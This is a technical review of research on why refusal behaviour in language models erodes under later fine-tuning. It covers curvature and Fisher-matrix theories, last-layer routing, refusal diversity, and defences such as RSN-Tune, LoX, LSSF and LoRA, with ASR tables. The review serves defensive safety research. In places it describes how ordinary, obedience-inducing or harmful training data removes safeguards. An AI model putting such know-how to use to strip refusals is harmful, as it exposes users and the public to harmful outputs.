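The theory applies when a model and a later task meet the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts. The first is that sensitivity is concentrated: d eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and all the rest add up to no more than a small number ε. The second is that training starts out nearly at right angles to those d directions. If g is the gradient of the new task and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the sensitive directions, then

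‖Pg‖ ≤ ε

The third part is called curvature coupling. As the weights move, the gradient changes too, and the matrix H of second derivatives of the new task's loss determines how. After a short training time t (roughly the number of steps times their size), the weights have moved by about

−tg + ½t²Hg

The first term is the original direction and the second is the bend. The condition requires the bend to point toward the sensitive directions, by at least some amount γ once their sensitivity is taken into account:

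‖F^½ PHg‖ ≥ γ

An example with two weights shows how this works. Let x be a weight that doesn't affect refusal and y one that does, both starting at 0, and let the loss on the new task be −x − xy. At the start, changing y does nothing for the task, so training moves only x. But once x is positive, raising y lowers the loss as well, so y starts to rise. For small t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the safety loss is ½λy², it comes to

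½λ(t²/2)² = λt⁴/8

As t doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, y rises from 0.005 to 0.02 and the safety loss becomes 16 times larger. In general, the theory gives a lower bound on the loss that grows like γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16.

If training points toward the sensitive directions from the start, the drift grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so safety degrades sooner. Under the fourth-power law, the loss grows more slowly at first and then more steeply, which could explain why some models seem stable for several steps and then suddenly stop refusing.

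### Does the fourth-power law hold?

The researchers behind the theory call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but their result covers only models and tasks that meet the condition. It also covers only a limited stretch of training. The bound on the drift is roughly

½γt² − εt

which is negative until t reaches 2ε/γ, so it guarantees nothing before then. Later on, terms that the calculation leaves out become too large to ignore. A company that trains a model for thousands of steps is probably well past the point where the law applies.

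The proof also has a gap. Its last step subtracts an error that may be as large as some multiple of t³. For small t, that can be far larger than t⁴ (at t = 0.01, t³ is a hundred times t⁴), so the error could cancel the whole bound.

The two-weight example shows that this can really happen. Keep the same task, but let the safety loss be

½λ(y − x²/2)²

At the start, this example has the same Fisher matrix as before, so it meets all three parts of the condition. But x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the expression in brackets stays close to zero and the model loses almost no safety, because training happens to follow the curve of the safe region. An appendix to the theory allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but only if the coupling outweighs the rotation, and here it doesn't. So curvature can bend training into the sensitive directions, but the condition as stated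 doesn't guarantee that this makes the model less safe.

Whether this happens in real models depends mostly on the coupling γ, which nobody measured. The researchers describe the calculation as computationally prohibitive. They checked the first part of the condition on small Qwen and Llama models, using gradients from 100 safe answers, and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Part of this pattern is guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, no matter how many weights the model has. Only the rapid decline within those 100 counts as evidence.

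Their other experiment tested an overlap score. If Δ is the weight change from later training, compressed at random to a manageable size, the score is

ΔᵀFΔ

which is twice the loss that the Fisher formula predicts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven sets of data, including dialogue summaries, school mathematics, bad medical advice and openly harmful answers. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated the data that made models harmful from the data that didn't. It failed on 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for their effect on safety. On Llama, these raised average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their overlap score did not stand out clearly from those of the benign sets.

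With LoRA, the score did not clearly predict harm. The researchers suggest that LoRA may introduce new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture, or that its effects depend more on the coupling they couldn't compute. Either is possible, but both leave the theory without a working test for the kind of fine-tuning that many companies use.

Even where the score works, it depends only on where the weights ended up, so it can't distinguish a path that curved into the sensitive directions from one that headed straight for them. The experiments also compared models only after training, so they don't show whether safety loss grew with the fourth power of time. Fine-tuning didn't always reduce safety. Training Llama with LoRA on dialogue summaries or mathematics left its harmfulness at 1.10, no higher than before.

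Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning moves a model in the wrong direction from the first step. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) compares the movement of a model's activations during harmless fine-tuning with a direction that points back toward an earlier stage of its training. The cosine between the two was 0.43 after the first update and reached 0.65 by step 20, well above what random movement would produce. Blocking movement in that direction lowered harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. If a model starts moving back immediately, curvature isn't needed to turn it that way. But these directions are in activation space, and a path that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions in weight space could still produce this result.

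### Refusal in the last layers

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing.

They first estimated a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in each layer. They used 100 harmful requests paired with refusals to measure safety, and 100 science questions paired with correct answers to measure general ability. In the baseline model, before the extra safety training, the strongest direction held 0.491 of the sensitivity to refusals and 0.271 of the sensitivity to science answers. Both figures are shares of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues, not of all the eigenvalues. The gap was wider in the second-to-last layer, at 0.718 against 0.223. By another count, about 8 directions mattered for refusals and 11 for science.

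Comparing refusals with science answers is a fairer test of concentration than looking at refusals alone, because the limit of 100 nonzero eigenvalues applies to both. But refusals resemble one another far more than science answers do. If 100 refusals all begin with an apology, their gradients will tend to point in similar directions, so some of the concentration may come from the wording.

Safety training then lowered the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became even flatter, but the largest eigenvalue of one feed-forward matrix in the last layer rose 11.2-fold. In a model trained on science questions and then on the same Alpaca examples, that eigenvalue rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning makes the output side of the model sharp again, and that this effect is specific to safety.

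The researchers took the running total after each layer, just before the model wrote its first token, and converted it into scores for possible next tokens. They then compared the highest score among tokens that begin a refusal with the highest among tokens that begin a helpful answer. In the safe model, the refusal score became the higher of the two near the output. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal scores still rose through the later layers, but the scores for complying rose earlier and went higher. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the refusal signal.

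They next copied the running total after a given layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one and measured what share of the difference in refusal margin this restored, much as Chen and colleagues did with neurons. Copying the running total after the last layer restored 96.9% of that difference. Copying in the other direction made the safe model's margin negative.

The 96.9% does not show that the last layer is responsible, because nearly any two versions of a model would give a figure like that. Only a rescaling and one matrix multiplication come between the last layer and the token scores, so a fine-tuned model given the safe model's final state has to produce almost the same scores as the safe model. The missing 3.1% shows only that those two operations changed a little. The figures for earlier layers are more informative, because the remaining fine-tuned layers still have to process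 the copied state. The effect of copying grew with depth and became dominant only at the last layer, so the later fine-tuned layers seem to have undone much of the refusal that the safe model's state would have produced.

### Quick recovery

If the refusal signal survives, a little training should be enough to reconnect it. After the model had trained on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0%, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without this extra safety training, starting the answer with a short apology lowered ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000.

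These results fit the routing account, but they also fit other explanations. Almost any language model is likely to continue with a refusal if its answer begins with an apology. Ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it, in which case quick recovery wouldn't show that any of the original safety training had survived. Guo and colleagues found that general ability mostly held after the repair, though one Llama version's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by 10.6 points. They did not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so it isn't clear whether the models could again tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just refused more of both.

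In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models toward a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed the training, and picked versions whose behaviour was back at about the original level. When they trained these versions on the first behaviour again, the models with a longer first round relearned it faster, although all of them started the last round behaving much the same. This held for safe answers, broadly harmful answers and the tone of film reviews. So training leaves something behind that doesn't show in the model's behaviour.

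*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion after finding that fine-tuning, with or without LoRA, largely preserved the shape of the loss on harmful content. The paper describes safety as having shifted to less influential parts of the weights. Together, these findings make it fairly likely that benign fine-tuning hides refusals more than it erases them. This helps developers who test and repair a model after fine-tuning, but not those who assume it is still safe.

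### Is an aligned model sharp or flat?

Under the Alignment Instability Condition, an aligned model is fragile because it sits in a sharp valley, where small moves in a few directions greatly reduce safety. Guo and colleagues measured an aligned model and found it about a hundred times flatter than before alignment. Sharpness and flatness can't both be the reason safety is fragile, at least not in the same sense of "sharp".

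Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. The condition requires a few eigenvalues to be much larger than the others, while the hundredfold drop concerns their absolute size. If eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 fall to 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the model is much flatter, but its sensitivity is just as concentrated. Nor would the flattening protect the model for long if the fourth-power law held. Dividing every eigenvalue by 100 divides γ² by 100, and since the bound grows with t⁴, training would reach the same loss after

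100^¼ ≈ 3.2

times as long. If training headed straight for the sensitive directions, the loss would grow with t² and the flatter model would last 10 times as long.

The larger problem is the measurement. The Fisher matrix in the formula averages over answers the model itself would give, but Guo and colleagues used a fixed set of refusals, and took their harmful requests from the data used for safety training. Suppose a single score controls whether a model refuses, and p is the probability that it does. The gradient of log p with respect to that score is 1 − p. Before safety training, let p be 0.1, so the squared gradient is 0.81. Afterwards let p be 0.91, so it is 0.0081, a hundred times smaller. The true Fisher information averages over both possible answers and comes to

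p(1 − p)

which is 0.09 before and about 0.08 after. It has hardly changed. So the hundredfold flattening may mostly show that the model had learned to produce those refusals.

The same applies to the sharpening after fine-tuning. If p falls from 0.91 to 0.7, the squared gradient rises from 0.0081 to 0.09, or about 11 times. A model that has become less likely to refuse will look sharper on this measure, whatever caused the change. It is also hard to blame sharpness because the aligned model was flat when the Alpaca training began. Guo and colleagues compared the model only before and after this training, so the sharpening could have helped cause the loss of refusals, or it could be another way of measuring that loss.

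This doesn't explain why only the last layers became sharper while the middle ones kept flattening, so the finding about location may still be right. The Fisher matrices in the February theory don't settle the dispute either, because its researchers also used fixed safe answers.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues provide some behavioural evidence for the sharp view. They define the alignment direction as the difference in weights between an aligned model and an unaligned one, and report that moving the weights at right angles to it quickly damages safety. They describe an aligned model as sitting in a "narrow safety basin". If this is correct, the finished model can be fragile in directions quite different from those in which safety training moved the weights.

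### Refusals that all look alike

Huang and colleagues explain the fragility of safety training without using Fisher information. In their theory, each step of ordinary fine-tuning makes the tokens in the training text more likely and takes probability away from whatever output is currently most likely. If a model gives nearly the same refusal every time, that refusal has a high probability and can lose a lot of it.

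In the simplest version, let S be the probability of a safe answer, aᵢ the probability of token i among safe answers, and bᵢ its probability among unsafe ones. The model's own distribution pushes S in the direction of

−S Σᵢ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σᵢ bᵢ²

where a negative value means less safe. They call this the rebound force. The training data adds a second term, the driving force, which is positive if the data looks more like the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones. Suppose S is 0.9 and the unsafe answers begin with any of ten tokens, each equally likely, so the sum of the bᵢ² is 0.1. If every refusal begins with the same token, the sum of the aᵢ² is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If refusals also begin with ten equally likely tokens, it is only −0.08.

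Huang and colleagues tested their theory by teaching Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to answer safely with four sets of data, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. Models with narrower safety data lost safety faster from the same starting level, even when trained on Alpaca. The narrower data also made the models less safe to begin with, and comparing them at the same level only partly corrects for that. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the forces directly in models this large, so they say only that the results are consistent with their theory. Still, they varied the safety training and tracked how ordinary fine-tuning wore it away in more detail than the two geometric studies did.

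Their theory gives another reason for a slow start and a sudden fall. Both forces act on S through the factor S(1 − S), which is 0.0099 when S is 0.99 and 0.25 when S is 0.5. If the forces stay the same, a model that nearly always answers safely changes slowly at first, then about 25 times faster by the time S reaches 0.5. So a sudden collapse isn't good evidence for the fourth-power law.

The two theories also disagree about what happens inside the model. Huang and colleagues assume that the way training on one text affects the model's behavior on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. The curvature theory depends on the effect of training on safety changing along the way. Researchers could test this by measuring how a step on Alpaca affects refusals at the start and again after 10 or 20 steps.

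### What would happen to a restricted safety update?

None of these researchers tested a safety update that was restricted from the start, so their theories only suggest what might happen to one.

The curvature theory gives reason to doubt that keeping safety at right angles to other abilities will protect it. Mou and colleagues found that a LoRA safety update overlaps little with the directions the original model uses most. If later training also begins at right angles to the directions that refusal depends on, that would meet the second part of the Alignment Instability Condition, and safety would still be at risk if the coupling were strong. A restricted update might make the coupling stronger or weaker, and the theory gives no reason to expect either.

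A model can have many sensitive directions even after a low-rank safety update. Sensitivity comes from gradients of the form δvᵀ, which depend on the inputs and error signals in the finished model. Every weight that helps produce a refusal can contribute to this sensitivity, including weights that safety training didn't change.

The routing account gives a more definite prediction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best balance of safety and reasoning by adapting only the middle layers of a 48-layer model. If benign fine-tuning mainly disrupts the last layers, refusals learned in the middle layers should be about as easy to lose as refusals from full-parameter training, because they still depend on the last layers. They should also be easy to restore, because the part of the model that learned to recognize and refuse harmful requests would be mostly intact. Later training might directly overwrite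 a safety update in the last layers, where Guo and colleagues found the sharpest change.

On the reversion account, how soon safety training reverses depends partly on how deep it is. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* treats alignment as a shallow move away from where much longer early training left the model. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains a small number of values, changed the weights more than full-parameter training did in most layers. So a restricted update isn't necessarily shallower, and we can't assume it will reverse sooner.

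If Huang and colleagues are right, the variety of a model's refusals matters more than the number of weights that changed. Updating a few neurons could produce varied refusals, even if full-parameter training on 1,000 copies of one apology would not. Most comparisons of restricted and full training use the same data for both, but the resulting models may still differ in how varied their refusals are. To check, researchers could sample each model's refusals before fine-tuning and add up the squared probabilities of their first tokens. If the restricted model has the higher total, its refusals are less varied and it should lose them sooner, even when both models start with the same attack success rate.

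## Does safety trained into few directions survive later fine-tuning?

The most direct test would train two copies of the same model to refuse, one with a restricted update and the other with full-parameter training, until both refused equally well. It would then train both on the same ordinary data. No published experiment appears to do all of this with a language model.

Mou and colleagues trained suitable pairs of models, one with LoRA and one with every weight free, but didn't then fine-tune them on another task. The models in each pair also weren't equally safe, since full training stopped more jailbreaks than LoRA did. If the LoRA models had lost their refusals sooner during later fine-tuning, their safety might have been easier to remove, or it might just have been weaker from the start. Coalson and Hong trained LoRA and full-parameter models that were much closer in safety, but compared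 them only on jailbreaks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman add safety to a finished reasoning model, and they warn readers not to confuse this with work on the effects of fine-tuning an aligned model.

The closest study to the missing experiment is on image generators. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared many ways of stopping Stable Diffusion from producing nudity, violence and other unwanted pictures. Some of these methods change how the model processes the prompt, some change its attention layers, and some retrain its weights more broadly. Alam and colleagues then fine-tuned the safe models on harmless images and measured how much more harmful their output became. Many of the models began producing harmful pictures again, while their image quality stayed high.

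The methods clearly differed in how long their safety lasted, but this is weak evidence about restricted updates. The methods also had different goals and training data, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of weights they changed. Alam and colleagues think the most durable methods lasted because they take the whole distribution of images into account instead of simply erasing a concept. Suppressing a type of image is also a different task from learning to refuse.

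### Training only neurons that other abilities don't use

Zhao and colleagues tested whether safety training with SN-Tune and RSN-Tune survives later fine-tuning. RSN-Tune ("robust" SN-Tune) leaves out foundation neurons, which they found by running their neuron search on Wikipedia text instead of harmful requests. They reason that training on a new task changes foundation neurons, so any refusal training stored there is at risk.

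They then trained the models on grade-school mathematics. The table shows the ASR on plain harmful requests. The first column of figures is for the released model, and the other three are for models after the mathematics training.

| Model | Before mathematics (%) | No extra safety training (%) | SN-Tune (%) | RSN-Tune (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 41 | 38 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36 | 79 | 72 | 41 |

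RSN-Tune changes fewer neurons than SN-Tune, yet more of its safety survived later fine-tuning. Weaker learning doesn't explain the difference, because Mistral scored 63.2% on mathematics with RSN-Tune and 63.4% with no extra safety training, and the Llama scores were just as close. So a narrower safety update can last longer, and the choice of neurons may matter more than their number.

In an earlier test, SN-Tune cut Mistral's ASR on plain harmful requests from 36% to 0%. Surprisingly, after the mathematics training the model was nearly as unsafe as one that never had the extra safety training. Zhao and colleagues don't give the RSN-Tune model's ASR before the mathematics training, but it can't have been lower than SN-Tune's 0%.

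The result is encouraging for the idea of keeping safety separate, but it covers only two models and one later task, and the scoring relied on keywords. The experiment didn't include a full-parameter version for comparison. It also didn't include a version that trained an equally small random selection of the safety neurons, so it isn't certain that avoiding the foundation neurons caused the improvement. Any smaller selection might have done as well.

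Zhao and colleagues suggest that RSN-Tune couldn't protect refusal completely because too few safety neurons were outside the foundation neurons. Later training may also have cancelled refusal by changing other weights, as it did when Wei and colleagues froze the safety weights.

### Strengthening six directions

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) strengthened a few directions of a safety update that had already been trained. They started with the base Llama-2-7B model, which has had no safety training, and trained it by preference optimization on 65,600 examples. Afterwards, it answered none of 100 harmful test requests.

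For each weight matrix, they split the safety update Δ into separate pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction v, writes along one output direction u, and has a size s. If the columns of U_k are the first k output directions, then

Proj_k(Δ) = U_k U_kᵀ Δ

keeps the first k pieces and drops the rest. Perin and colleagues added only this part of the update to the base model and looked for the smallest k that brought ASR to within one percentage point of the fully aligned model. Six directions were enough.

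That is six directions in each of the 224 matrices in Llama-2-7B's layers, so the model still had more than 1,300 in total. But six per matrix is a small part of what safety training changed. On average, the ten largest directions accounted for only about 15% of the update's squared size, and the rest was spread over thousands of others.

LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, then adds the six directions a second time:

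W_LoX = W_base + Δ + α Proj_k(Δ)

Perin and colleagues mostly set α to 1.25, which makes the six largest pieces 2.25 times as big and leaves the others unchanged. With k = 1, for example, pieces of size 4, 2 and 1 would become 9, 2 and 1. Rescaling takes some arithmetic but no further training.

They then fine-tuned the models with and without LoX on five datasets. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model without LoX on the same data with some safety examples mixed in. The table shows ASR after fine-tuning.

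| Later training data | No defence (%) | LoX (%) | Safety examples mixed in (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Examples meant to make the model obedient | 84.3 | 42.3 | 14 |
| Harmful answers | 63 | 9 | 57 |

Mixing in safety examples worked at least as well as LoX on every set except the harmful one, even though they made up only 2.5% of the ordinary data. It also left the model slightly worse at the new tasks than LoX or no defence did. Mathematics accuracy was 37.1% with no defence, 36.5% with LoX and 36.3% with safety examples. Helpfulness after training on Dolly, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.07, 2.23 and 1.94 in the same order. A company that controls the later training would probably do best to mix in safety examples. LoX is designed for developers who release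 the weights and can't make others do this.

The protection was weaker under longer training. When Perin and colleagues trained on Dolly for up to six passes and picked the most helpful version of each model, ASR was 60% without LoX and 33% with it. When they trained on mathematics, the figures were 16% and 5%, but at the highest learning rate LoX gave no advantage.

Even before any later training, LoX also lowered the model's average helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 and shortened some of its refusals to a single word. With α at 1.5, the model started producing nonsense. Perin and colleagues did not report how often it refused harmless requests.

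The results were less consistent on other models. On a Llama-2 model given preference training on only 22,500 examples, LoX lowered ASR after fine-tuning on mathematics from 47% to 13%, but raised it from 69.3% to 81.3% after fine-tuning on the obedience examples. On two versions of Mistral-7B, LoX lowered ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only 3 points, from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%.

### Is it the concentration or the strength?

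LoX concentrates the safety update further by giving its six largest directions an even bigger share. Safety usually lasted longer with LoX, which is fairly good evidence against a simple rule that more concentrated safety is easier to lose.

LoX doesn't show that concentration protects safety, because it also makes the update stronger. As with pruning, a model that refuses more strongly can lose more of that strength before it complies, even if its refusals depend on the same few directions.

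Perin and colleagues found something similar when they measured ASR at many points around the aligned model, moving the weights along the direction that LoX strengthens and along the average direction of later fine-tuning. The aligned model was in a narrow safe region, close to its edge. LoX moved it to a flatter area farther from the edge, so the same fine-tuning no longer moved it out of the safe region.

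Extra preference training also suggests that strength matters. Perin and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-2-7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples, and all of them started with an ASR of 0% or 1%. After the mathematics training, the version with the least data had an ASR of 33% according to the paper's text, but 47% or 53% according to its tables. The version with the most data had an ASR of 15% according to the text, and 11% or 15% according to the tables. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in all of these figures the version with the most data had a lower ASR than the one with the least.

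So matching the models' starting ASR, as the ideal experiment would, may not be enough, because models with the same ASR can differ a great deal in how long they keep refusing during later fine-tuning.

These models also provide slight evidence for the fragility hypothesis. Recovering safety took six directions per matrix in the model trained on 65,600 safety examples, but only three in the model trained on 22,500. Safety was therefore less concentrated in the first model, which was also the more durable one. But that model had nearly three times as much safety training, which alone could explain its greater durability.

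Perin and colleagues think fine-tuning removes safety by counteracting the largest directions of the safety update. As evidence, they compare the share of the update that lies along those directions before and after mathematics training. The share beforehand is

R = ‖Proj_k(Δ)‖ / ‖Δ‖

and for the share afterwards they replace Δ with Δ plus the change from later training. The share fell in every model, and it fell further in the models that lost more safety.

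The share R can fall even if later training changes nothing along the safety directions. Suppose the safety update has length 3 along those directions and 4 at right angles to them. Its total length is 5, so R is 0.6. If mathematics training then adds a change of length 12 at right angles to both, the total length becomes 13 and R drops to 0.23, although the part along the safety directions is still 3.

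The reported figures fit this explanation well. If the later change points in a random direction and is g times as long as the safety update, then in a matrix with 4,096 output directions the share afterwards should be about

√((R² + g²k/4096) / (1 + g²))

In the model with the most preference training, R for the ten largest directions fell from 0.387 to 0.218, which the formula reproduces if g is 1.5. With the same g, it predicts 0.36 for 100 directions and 0.53 for 500, close to the measured values of 0.369 and 0.531. So mathematics training seems to have changed the safety directions about as much as chance would predict, as Ponkshe and colleagues found with other models.

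For the model with the least preference training, g has to be about 2.4. Both models had the same mathematics training, so the most likely reason for the difference is that this model had a shorter safety update. This is only a rough calculation based on averages, but it suggests that more preference data made safety last longer partly by making the safety update larger.

An experiment by Perin and colleagues partly separates strength from the number of directions. They varied both k and α and trained each model on the obedience examples. The table shows the average ASR over three runs; without LoX, it was 84.3%.

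| Directions strengthened in each matrix | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.6 | 93.6 | 46.7 | 42.3 |
| 100 | 77.0 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 37.6 |
| 500 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 68.3 |
| All | 51.0 | 85.7 | 84.7 | not tested |

With α at 1, strengthening all the directions doubled the length of the safety update but gave no protection. Strengthening only the top 100 made the update about 45% longer and lowered ASR to 7.3%. So a bigger update isn't enough, and it matters which directions are strengthened.

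At α = 0.5, however, strengthening everything worked best, and strengthening six directions made the model less safe than doing nothing. Results also varied widely between runs. With six directions and α = 1.25, the setting used for the main results, the three runs gave 12%, 38% and 77%. On Alpaca, six directions did best at every strength tested. The larger directions probably matter more for safety, but any single cell of the table is weak evidence.

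Perin and colleagues showed that six directions are enough to restore refusal, but they didn't test whether the model could refuse without them. The thousands of smaller directions might together produce refusals too. If so, it would be wrong to call safety concentrated just because six directions are sufficient.

To find the smallest sufficient k, they also built a model with only six directions of the safety update, and it refused about as well as the fully aligned model. Fine-tuning both models on Dolly would have shown whether safety confined to six directions is lost faster than safety from the whole update, starting from about the same ASR, but they report no such test. Even that test wouldn't have answered the question for LoRA, because directions picked out of a finished update may differ from those learned when training is limited to a few.

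### Putting refusal back

If refusal fits into a small part of the weights, a developer may be able to keep a copy of that part and add it back after later training. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LSSF* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made an unsafe copy of each model and subtracted its weights from those of the safe original. They call the difference, δ, the safety vector.

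A safety vector can also contain changes that harm other abilities, so they add back only part of it. They run 128 harmful requests, paired with refusals, through the safe model and record what each weight matrix outputs. If the columns of U are the main directions of those outputs, the repaired weights are

W_repaired = W_tuned + α UUᵀδ

where W_tuned are the weights after later training and α sets the strength of the repair. The full method also gives extra weight to the strongest directions.

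The number of directions the method keeps varies from matrix to matrix. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the outputs' total squared size, it contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to a sum called the entropy. The method adds directions, starting with the largest share, until their contributions reach a chosen fraction of the entropy. Suppose four directions have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, they contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375, for a total of 1.75. If the chosen fraction is half, the method needs at least 0.875, so it keeps the first two directions, which contribute 1.

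The table shows the share of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, that the fine-tuned models handled safely before and after the repair. The last column gives the score on the new task, measured by accuracy for the classification tasks and by similarity to a reference answer for the medical task.

| Later training | Model | Safe responses (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying news, LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | 9 → 100 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
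| Classifying news, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 → 100 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
| Classifying questions, LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 100 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Classifying questions, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 → 100 | 0.63 → 0.64 |
| Medical answers, all weights | Qwen2.5-7B | 21 → 99 | 0.44 → 0.42 |
| Medical answers, all weights | Llama-3.1-8B | 11 → 99 | 0.44 → 0.42 |

The repair restored safety almost completely and hardly affected the new skill. An older method, RESTA, uses the whole safety vector and lowered Llama's score on medical answers to 0.18 and its accuracy at classifying questions to 0.25. Using only part of the vector seems to avoid most of these side effects.

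A second experiment suggests the same. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training against jailbreaks, which raised its share of safe responses on a jailbreak test from 81% to 92%. But its score on hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0 after full-parameter training, and to 31.4 after LoRA. When they added only the main safety directions of either update to the original model, it kept the safety gain and still scored about 68 on reasoning. Selecting those directions after training prevented the damage, which LoRA's low-rank update alone had not done.

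Some of LSSF's success may come from how Zhou and colleagues set up the test. They appear to have mixed harmful examples into the later training data from the same collection they had used to make the unsafe copy. The safety vector would then undo the damage almost exactly, because it reverses the effect of very similar data. Damage from purely ordinary data might need a different repair. They also didn't report whether the repaired models refused harmless requests.

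The repair is also only loosely "low-rank". At one setting, the shares of directions kept in two matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so at least one matrix kept more than 30% of its directions. Zhou and colleagues describe the safety directions as separate from general ability, but Ponkshe and colleagues did not find such a separation. The good task scores show that the repair did little harm, but the directions it used could still matter for other abilities.

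LSSF makes it plausible that safety confined to a few directions is easy to restore. Showing that it is easier to restore than safety spread more widely would require repairing models of both kinds, but Zhou and colleagues did not vary how their models had learned to refuse. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with just ten safety examples in models whose safety training had not been restricted, so easy recovery may not depend on confining safety.

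Either kind of repair helps only if the person running the model wants it to refuse. Perin and colleagues give this as a reason to strengthen safety before release, since an attacker who has trained away a model's refusals won't restore them.

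## Does restricting later fine-tuning protect safety?

A company that fine-tunes a safe model for its own work can restrict that fine-tuning, for example by using LoRA. If that preserves refusals, we learn how to fine-tune a safe model, but not whether its original safety training should have been confined to a few weights.

LoRA can appear to protect safety strongly. Guo and colleagues found that their models lost most of their refusals after a little full-parameter training on Alpaca, and they repeated that training with LoRA at rank 32. The table gives their results for the released models. Each cell gives the results before training, after 100 examples and, in a separate run, after 5,000 examples.

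| Model | Later training | ASR (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 6.2 / 75.4 / 71.2 | 68.6 / 55.0 / 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 6.2 / 2.4 / 44.8 | 68.6 / 68.2 / 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All weights | 7.3 / 63.6 / 57.9 | 74.3 / 69.7 / 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3 / 4.5 / 9.1 | 74.3 / 74.2 / 71.7 |

After LoRA training on 100 examples, both models refused slightly more harmful requests than before. After 5,000, Llama answered nearly half of them, while Qwen answered far fewer. Extra safety training beforehand didn't help Qwen keep refusing. The versions trained on 256 and about 10,000 extra safety examples both answered 0% of harmful requests at first, but after LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples they answered 21.2% and 16.7%, compared with 9.1% for the released model.

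Larger amounts of data can do more damage. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, using rank-8 LoRA on only two of the attention matrices. The model's attack success rate (ASR) reached 86.7%. LoRA also gave no protection against harmful data. After training on 100 harmful examples, ASR was 95.8% with LoRA and 95.5% with full-parameter training.

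### Less damage or less training?

Full-parameter training harmed general ability much more than LoRA did. Llama's MMLU score fell by almost 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was close to 25, the score expected from guessing. Few companies would knowingly use such a model. The two methods therefore differed in how much they changed the model overall, as well as in rank, and LoRA may have preserved refusals only because it changed the model less.

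The training settings don't settle this. For 100 examples, full-parameter training took 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, while LoRA took at most 20 steps at 0.0002. LoRA's rate was four times as high, but the same rate means different things in the two methods. If G is the gradient for the whole weight matrix, the gradients for LoRA's two thin matrices are

GAᵀ for B, and BᵀG for A

LoRA adds a product of two matrices, BA, to the weights. B starts at zero, which makes A's gradient zero, so only B changes in the first step. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, that step changes the weights by −ηGAᵀA, where G is the gradient for the full weights. Full-parameter training would change them by −ηG. If the rank is 1 and A has length 0.1, LoRA's change is at most a hundredth as large. Common optimizers rescale their steps, so the actual ratio will differ, but the learning rates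 alone still don't determine how much the weights change.

A better check is to compare runs that did similar damage to general ability. The closest pair comes from the Qwen version with 256 extra safety examples. Full-parameter training on 100 Alpaca examples lowered its MMLU score by 3.1 points and raised its ASR to 72.4%. LoRA training on 5,000 examples lowered MMLU by 2.4 points and raised ASR to only 21.2%. The LoRA run used 50 times as much data, so the model probably learned at least as much about following Alpaca's instructions. This is fairly good evidence that, on Qwen, LoRA protected safety beyond just reducing the overall damage. The Llama results contain no pair this close.

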